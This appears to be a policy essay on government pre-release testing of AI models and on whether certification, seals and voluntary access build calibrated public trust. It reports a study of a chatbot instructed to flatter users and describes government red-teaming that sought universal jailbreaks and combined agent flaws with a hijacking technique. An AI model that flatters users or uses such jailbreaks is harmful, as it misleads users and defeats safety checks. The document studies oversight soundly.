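Bad news about a system might change people's behavior even if good news doesn't reliably do so. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a chatbot that flattered its users. UK AISI partly funded the work. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. Earlier research had found that such conversations make people less willing to repair a relationship.

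One group saw no label, and the others saw one in a banner that stayed above the chat. The mildest label identified the chatbot only as AI and had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. A stronger label warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. The strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The table compares the two stronger labels with no label. Effects are in standard deviations, so −0.10 means a fall equal to a tenth of the typical spread in answers.

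| What people reported | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

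Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence over them, and that they may offer "a false sense of protection". The results show a less sharp contrast, because the effects on opinions of the chatbot were also small, and people's belief that they were in the right fell nearly as much as the chatbot's perceived objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. For the strongest label, the results rule out an improvement of that size in willingness to repair the conflict, but not a fall of that size in people's belief that they were right, where the plausible range extends to −0.20.

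Even on the more generous reading, a prominent and specific warning did little to protect people during the conversation it described. A published finding about a model's faults would probably do less, because most users would see it days or months before using the model. Evaluators who want to make users safer may therefore achieve more by getting the developer to change the model than by telling the public about its faults.

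### Reading too much into official approval

People can also misunderstand what an official review covers. The best-known evidence is about medicines. *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) describes an online trial by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin with about 3,000 people, 39% of whom believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. But the FDA can approve a drug with modest benefits, and some of the drug's serious side effects may be discovered only after far more people have taken it.

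The misunderstanding affected people's choices. Participants chose between two drugs with the same benefits and harms, one newly approved and the other eight years older. The older drug was safer because doctors had had more time to discover any rare side effects. Slides published by the National Academies show that 66% still chose the new one, compared with 47% of people who also read a short note saying that rare but serious side effects may emerge after a drug goes on sale.

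A seal can also lead people to assume things that nobody checked. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it led shoppers to expect better products.

A similar mistake about AI could be larger. The FDA examines whether a drug works and must approve it before a company can sell it. The American tests of AI models don't examine whether the answers are any good, and developers can release a model without such approval. Suppose a chatbot starts with a 10% chance of a serious weapons-related fault and a 10% chance of giving dangerous medical advice, and testing and repairs cut the chance of the weapons-related fault to 2%. Someone who assumes that the government checked "safety" in general may put both risks at 2%. She will then underestimate the medical risk, which matters most when she asks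 about her medication, by a factor of five.

People may make this mistake less often with AI. Americans know the FDA and have long assumed that it protects them, but few have probably heard of the government's AI testers, so many may draw no conclusion from their involvement. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy*, another company summary of academic research, still gives some reason for concern. It reports that in interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 ordinary users, the users viewed certification more positively than the experts did. The experts wanted systems to be checked again whenever they changed, while the users preferred an annual check. Developers can update a chatbot many times a year, so people who rely on an annual check may be using a version that no evaluator has examined.

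### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear recent case of a product that failed after regulators certified it. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots couldn't override it in time. Regulators around the world then grounded the model.

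The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX, but Boeing employees acting as its representatives did much of the safety analysis. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees in this role perceived "undue pressure" from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. FAA managers also overruled their own engineers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing when it should have verified the company's work independently. Officials could make the same mistake if they work with the same few AI developers for years and depend on them for access and technical explanations.

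Public opinion of the FAA held up better than one might expect. YouGov's *A majority (56%) believe that flying these days is "very safe"* found that, soon after the grounding, Americans said by 42% to 14% that the agency did a good job of regulating air safety. Most respondents also thought it could have acted sooner, and about as many thought it put protecting the industry first as thought it put protecting passengers first. Still, 56% considered flying very safe, which suggests that people could fault the agency's response and think badly of Boeing while trusting air travel as a whole.

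Travelers were more critical in surveys about the certification itself. In market research published by Defense Daily, two in five thought the FAA had not done an adequate job when it first certified the plane, and 60% worried that Boeing was too close to the agency. In a survey by the consultancy Atmosphere Research, described in Travel Market Report, 56% of business passengers and 44% of leisure passengers considered the relationship "too cozy".

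Boeing's 737 Max fared worse. BofA Securities surveyed 2,135 Americans in December 2019, while the FAA was still reviewing Boeing's repairs. According to CBS News' *Americans who know of Boeing's 737 Max don't want to fly*, only 20% of those who knew of the plane considered it safe and would have flown on it then. Six in ten of the others, or 48% of everyone who knew of the plane, would have waited at least six months after the FAA cleared it. A second official approval would not have been enough on its own for this group. They apparently wanted to see the plane fly safely first, much as the people in the bacteria experiment went by how the system had performed.

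Passengers' behavior looks different from what they said in surveys. *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined bookings on two routes flown by American Airlines and Air Canada and found no statistically significant sign that travelers avoided the MAX. Two routes are a small sample, and the thesis came out before the plane returned to service. American's first flights after the return were full, but Skift (2021) points out that they carried officials and aviation fans, and that the following days fell in a busy holiday period. Henry Harteveldt, the president of Atmosphere Research, told Skift that "far fewer people" would actively avoid the MAX than claimed they would in surveys.

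The DC-10, an earlier aircraft, set a precedent. A 1989 crash in Iowa revived doubts about the plane, but resistance to flying on it had practically disappeared by the end of that year, according to INFORMS (2020), a society for operations research. Airlines' pricing software may help reduce such resistance, because it lowers fares on flights that people avoid, and a passenger who takes a cheap seat and lands safely has less reason to object next time.

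Full planes are weak evidence that trust in the MAX recovered. About half of the Americans in the BofA survey didn't know what a MAX was or that regulators had grounded it. A travel writer told Fortune (2020) that most travelers pay no attention to the type of aircraft, and that the pandemic had drawn attention away from the MAX's history. Passengers who don't know which plane they are boarding haven't decided to trust it. Similarly, many people who use AI inside another company's product don't know which model it runs on, so they haven't decided to trust that model.

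The polls don't show how much trust the FAA lost, either. AP-NORC's *Despite recent safety incidents, most adults think air travel is generally safe* (2024) reports that only about 20% of adults had a great deal of confidence in federal agencies' work on air safety in January 2024, after further manufacturing problems at Boeing. This doesn't show a fall from YouGov's 42%, because "a great deal of confidence" is a higher bar than "a good job". Later changes in trust also have other causes. Audacy's *Americans' confidence in air travel safety dips slightly after Washington plane crash* reports that Democrats and independents lost faith in the government's ability to keep flying safe, but this followed a different accident and a change of president.

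The MAX case also can't show that certification made the backlash worse. That would require a comparison with a similar plane that crashed without official approval, and airlines don't fly unapproved planes. The case does show that people can keep using a product whose approval they doubt. But it is a poor guide to how people would react if an AI system failed in an area that governments test. Air passengers bear the risk of a crash themselves, but if a chatbot helps someone attack a hospital, most of the victims will never have used it. They can't protect themselves by choosing another chatbot, so they may direct more of their anger at the developer and the government.

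### Why higher trust can be a bad result

A rise in trust, which a developer or government might cite to show that testing works, is good only if it matches the quality of the systems. Suppose two medical chatbots each answer 200 questions, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 40%. The public can't tell them apart and follows 75% of the advice from each. If a campaign announces that the government has tested both chatbots, the public follows 85% of the advice from each. If the campaign instead reports how accurate each chatbot is, the public follows 90% of the good one's advice and 40% of the bad one's.

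| What the public hears | Average share of advice followed | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 195 | 105 |
| "The government tested both" | 85% | 221 | 119 |
| How accurate each one is | 65% | 194 | 66 |

After the informative announcement, people follow almost as many correct answers as they did at the start and 39 fewer wrong ones, but their average trust falls by ten points. Anyone judging by a trust poll would therefore call the announcement a failure and the campaign a success. The campaign leads people to follow more correct answers but also more wrong ones, so it leaves them worse off if a wrong answer about medication does much more harm than a correct one does good.

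Too little trust is also harmful, because people who avoid a reliable system lose its benefits. A single bad outcome can put them off for poor reasons, as it did with FinBot. A good test result should raise trust in a system people had underrated, provided they understand the result. To check this, researchers would have to measure both people's trust and the system's actual performance, but most surveys measure only trust.

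Vigilance fell slightly in the bacteria experiment, which would be harmless if people relaxed only about the dangers that a certifier had ruled out. A user loses nothing if she stops worrying that a tested model could help terrorists, but she is less safe if the test also leads her to stop checking the model's advice about her tax return.

### What a calibrated message would say

The research on medicines suggests how to write a better announcement. The National Academy of Medicine's *FDA and the Media* recommends that the FDA routinely tell the public that a new drug's long-term benefits and harms are uncertain because its track record is short. The note about side effects in the trial by Schwartz and Woloshin gave this warning and changed what people chose. The slides from the National Academies also include a proposal to flag new drugs for their first few years on the market.

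For an AI model, a calibrated message would name the dangers that evaluators tested, what they found, what the developer changed and which version the results apply to. It would also name some things that people are likely to assume the government checked when it didn't. An invented example might read:

> In October 2026, government evaluators spent three weeks testing whether this model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They found two ways around its safeguards. The developer has fixed one and watches for attempts to use the other. The evaluators did not test whether the model's answers are accurate, how it handles personal data or whether it is suitable for children. The government does not approve AI models for sale. These results apply to version 3.1 and may not hold for later versions.

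This notice would reassure people less than "tested by the government" and might alarm some readers. A developer might reasonably complain that a competitor that had not shared its system with the government had no such notice on its product.

Such a message could still fail. The banners above the flattering chatbot were specific and prominent, yet people's decisions hardly changed. The drug note worked better, perhaps because people saw it while choosing between two products and it gave them a reason to prefer one. A notice about an AI test would probably help most at a similar point, for instance when a hospital or a parent is comparing several chatbots.

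Researchers could check whether people understand the message by asking them which risks the government had examined and whether it had approved the model. If many readers said the government had checked the medical advice, the message would need rewriting, even if it had raised their trust.

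## When early access is mainly for show

Performative transparency is openness that creates an impression of accountability without exposing the developer to any real check. Early access fits this definition if the developer would have released the same product on the same day, with the same public announcement, even after government evaluators found a serious problem. A useful definition has to leave out motive, because a company may let a government test its model out of real concern, for good publicity or for both, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

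### Five questions an outsider can ask

Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the answers to five questions provide evidence.

| Question | Evidence of a real check | Evidence of display |
|---|---|---|
| Was access early and deep enough to find problems? | Weeks with the model before launch, including versions without safeguards | Access after launch, or only to the finished product |
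| Could the evaluators choose their tests? | They set their own methods and could follow up surprises | They repeated tests that the developer had picked |
| Could a finding delay or change the release? | The developer said in advance what would stop a launch, or has changed products after earlier tests | The developer promised only to consider the results |
| Can anyone outside check? | The evaluators publish their own account | Only the developer describes the testing |
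| Does refusing or failing carry a cost? | A fine, a lost sale or a blocked launch | Bad press at most |

Several of these questions reflect concerns that Brundage and colleagues raise about outside assessments of AI companies. They point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information, usually under contracts whose terms are rarely public. They also want auditors to set their own criteria rather than just confirm an approach the company has already chosen.

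Adding up the answers would be misleading, because one bad answer can cancel several good ones. If evaluators have time to find only 5% of a model's serious faults, a developer that fixes everything they report will still remove only 5%. If evaluators have months and find 60%, but the developer fixes one in ten of those, it will remove 6%.

The American arrangements keep most details confidential, so a demanding evaluation can leave as little public trace as an empty one. An announcement alone therefore gives the public no good reason to believe that the check was real, but the missing details don't show that it was fake.

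Good answers to all five questions still wouldn't be proof. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say that auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now and describe the lowest as the most that current practice achieves. Even the best evaluators today therefore depend partly on what the developer tells them.

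### Testing that changed a product

The most detailed public account of a government test that led to changes comes from a developer, OpenAI. According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the evaluators versions of the models with some safeguards removed, unreleased prototypes of other safeguards, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the evaluators could keep attacking.

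The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a safeguard whatever the user asks for. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tried again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led OpenAI to repair the product, change how it enforced its policies or retrain its classifiers. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the attacker was developing it.

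OpenAI's work with CAISI that summer is a weaker example of testing before release. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version that customers already had. The two flaws that OpenAI fixed within a day were therefore in a released product.

Those flaws also show why evaluators need time. CAISI at first thought that attackers couldn't use them, and only after further analysis did it find a way to combine them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. If its access had ended after the first analysis, CAISI might truthfully have reported that it had found no usable attack.

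Under a similar arrangement, Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to its Claude systems at different stages of development, CyberScoop reported. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon says the researchers' findings led Anthropic to change the design of its safeguards, and quotes UK AISI's public praise for the collaboration. The praise confirms that the work took place but doesn't show how well each fix worked.

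### Access that came late or not at all

On March 25, 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone. It published nothing about safety testing at the time, according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models, but when Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested this one, the company didn't answer. Google later told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release.

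In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, promising to be open about how it evaluated safety unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. It was to share details too sensitive to publish with the government of its home country, which for Google is the United States.

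Under this wording, late access for British evaluators isn't clearly a breach. The complaint about Google's silence is stronger, although the exceptions give the company room to defend itself. *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter* reports that Google DeepMind had already called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", and that Google published a simplified six-page document on the model three weeks after launch. When a promise has such broad exceptions, it is hard to show whether a company kept its word.

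In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Oral (2026), in *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, adds that only selected American organizations could use the model at first. Few British users were therefore relying on its safeguards, but a model that is unusually good at hacking can affect people in countries where it isn't available.

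Later that month, the White House asked to review other new models ahead of Britain. A senior official quoted by Kelly called this the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out", which suggests a standing rule rather than a response to one worrying system. On October 12, after the administration had changed course, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI would keep its access before release, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

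The table applies the five questions to UK AISI's role in three of these cases.

| Question | OpenAI's safeguards, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Mythos 5.1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and deep enough? | Yes, with unusually deep access from May | Not for the March release | No access |
| Free to choose tests? | Largely, though OpenAI's policies defined misuse | Unknown | No tests |
| Able to change or delay the release? | Changed the safeguards; power to delay unknown | Too late for the March release, but perhaps not for later versions | No |
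| Open to outside checks? | Partly; most details come from OpenAI | Barely; Google confirmed UK AISI's role months later | Outsiders know only that UK AISI didn't get the model |
| Costly to refuse or fail? | No known penalty | Bad press and a letter from lawmakers | Bad press |

Access was voluntary in all three cases, so no developer faced a formal penalty for refusing it. OpenAI's case still looks like a real check because OpenAI repeatedly changed its product in response to findings. Google's late access did little to check the March launch, though it may have contributed something afterward.

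The missing test of Mythos 5.1 is a different problem, because an open refusal can't mislead anyone into thinking that British evaluators approved the model. Anthropic would be putting on a show only if it advertised its partnership with UK AISI in a way that implied such approval.

These cases can't establish how often early access is mainly for show. Developers publicize tests that went well, and reporters look for broken promises, so the public may never hear about ordinary evaluations that found and changed little.

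### Promises compared with public evidence

In a broader study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that made commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

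The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies had more to show the public on some of the indicators closest to early access than on others.

| What the company does | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
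| Has outsiders attack its models to find faults | 8 |
| Publishes its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Tests its models for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps sell them, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point on sharing information with the government, for their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

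The forum that all 16 had joined was a consortium run by the same institute. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to give the government non-public information. Membership still raised the average score for information sharing, which was 53% across four indicators but 38% without the indicator for forum membership. If companies can earn credit just by joining a forum, they can appear to have half kept a promise while sharing very little information.

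A score of zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and some may have tested models or briefed officials in private. The scores are therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how companies behave. Being so hard to verify is a serious weakness in commitments meant to earn public trust. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise "can give the illusion that the company is taking significant action" when it has changed nothing.

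The scores are also almost two years old. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed agreements with CAISI, so by the same standard four of the 16 companies would now earn the point for sharing information with the government. xAI, the fifth developer with an agreement, was not among the 16.

### What developers say they will do about a bad result

An evaluator's warning has more force if the developer has said in advance how it will respond. After the Seoul summit, twelve companies published safety frameworks, their policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

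Aviation developed these standards over decades, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for an industry as young as AI. But they also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

The frameworks' vague wording matters most for early access. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several judge their own models' risk relative to models competitors have already released, so one company's lower standards could give the others an excuse to lower theirs. Under such a policy, evaluators could report an alarming result and the developer could still release the model without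 breaking its commitments.

Independent oversight was also weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Six companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, which could fill some of this gap. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification.

These scores describe written policies, and a company can act more or less firmly than its policy requires. Still, outsiders need a precise policy to compare what evaluators found with what the developer had said it would do, even if the evaluators publish everything.

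### An easy certificate and the companies it attracted

There is evidence from website privacy seals that a certificate that is easy to get can attract untrustworthy companies. In the 2000s, the best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what they said about themselves. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than others.

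Edelman took about half a million of the most visited websites from an internet provider's list and judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's programs on isolated virtual computers to check for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
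|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 17 in 10,000 trustworthy ones, a difference that could exist even if the seal made no site worse. Seeing the seal should have made a rational visitor slightly more suspicious, although about 95% of the sites that carried it were trustworthy.

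The difference between sites with and without seals remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or collected email addresses. This suggests that sites with seals looked worse for reasons beyond being more complex and so having more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The problem also appears to have grown. Edelman estimated that none of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, assuming that sites hadn't changed their behavior since they joined.

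TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every site that earned one had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. If 8% of applicants were untrustworthy and TRUSTe's demands cut that share to 5.4%, the process would have improved those sites, but the share would still be higher than the 2.5% among sites that never applied.

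A better objection for TRUSTe would have been that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, while the seal mainly concerned privacy policies. Edelman replies that users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he wasn't a neutral judge of its data.

BBBOnLine, a rival program, examined applicants more closely. Its sites did better than average, but with only three untrustworthy sites among 287, the difference was not statistically significant. Its strictness also kept it small. It had issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants. A stricter check may therefore give people more information about each company but cover fewer companies.

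Early government access doesn't seem to have attracted companies with poor practices so far. The two developers with government agreements in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic, had the highest scores in the study of White House commitments. Without the point they earned for the agreements, OpenAI still comes first and Anthropic ties with Google. The scores measure public evidence of good practice rather than safety. Officials choose which developers to work with, whereas any website could apply for a TRUSTe seal. But TRUSTe's early members also looked good. The risk would grow if many more developers could easily get an agreement and advertise it without anyone publishing the test results.

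### When people suspect a seal

People can also see a seal as a sales trick, and their suspicion may spread to the company that displays it. *Why So Skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) studied this in an online experiment with 757 American adults. Participants looked at the website of MyCloudDrive, a fictional file-storage service, which displayed a "Trusted Cloud" security seal from the Cloud Protection Alliance, also fictional.

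All participants except a control group then read a magazine article about the seal. The researchers randomly varied whether the article described the seal as reliable and whether it described the issuer as credible. Participants whose article praised both doubted the seal and the issuer less than those whose article criticized either one. When the article praised the seal but criticized the issuer, people considered the seal about as unreliable as when the article criticized both.

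People who mistrusted the issuer also tended to mistrust MyCloudDrive, partly because they thought it was using the seal to manipulate them. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned the articles but not people's suspicions.

Lins and colleagues describe a "boomerang effect", in which a doubtful seal harms the company it was supposed to help. But every participant saw the seal, including those in the control group. The experiment shows that a doubted seal does worse than a credible one, but it didn't test whether a doubted seal does worse than no seal. A developer therefore can't conclude from it that keeping a government test quiet would have been safer.

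Participants became suspicious only after reading specific criticism, such as readers might find in an article about late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Similar criticism could later be made of TRUSTe, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites display its seal without adequate checks, as Lins and colleagues recount. If a similar story broke about a government evaluator, even developers that had cooperated fully could lose public trust, because people would associate them with that evaluator.

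### What access can achieve even if it is partly for show

Defenders of voluntary access can reply that it builds the skills and habits needed for later laws. A government can't write sensible testing rules if its staff have never examined an advanced model, and companies have to learn how to share one securely. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and UK AISI gives governments the hands-on experience to develop sound technical practices.

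The history of safety frameworks supports the reply. Companies began publishing them voluntarily, and lawmakers then built on them. Signatories of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a vague framework is hard to violate. Still, a company that breaks its framework now faces some legal risk, which it did not when frameworks were purely voluntary.

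Voluntary programs can also delay rules, as the history of privacy seals suggests. According to Edelman, TRUSTe's founding companies preferred a private seal to the regulation the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules on online privacy. Ten years later, Edelman was urging it to reconsider. Voluntary access to AI models is more likely to lead to useful rules if evaluators publish what they learn about testing, and more likely to delay them if companies can cite the existence of agreements as proof that nothing more is necessary.

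Testing can reduce risk even when the developer only wants publicity, because fixing a fault stops attackers from exploiting it. Publicity may even persuade some companies to let evaluators in. If a government turned away every developer with a commercial motive, it would have few models to test.

A company's motive can still affect the next test. A company that only wants good publicity has reason to offer evaluators limited time, a narrow subject or a product it already knows is strong, and to refuse access when it expects poor results. Those choices would be harder to hide if agreements set the length and depth of access in advance and let evaluators publish when a developer fell short of those terms.
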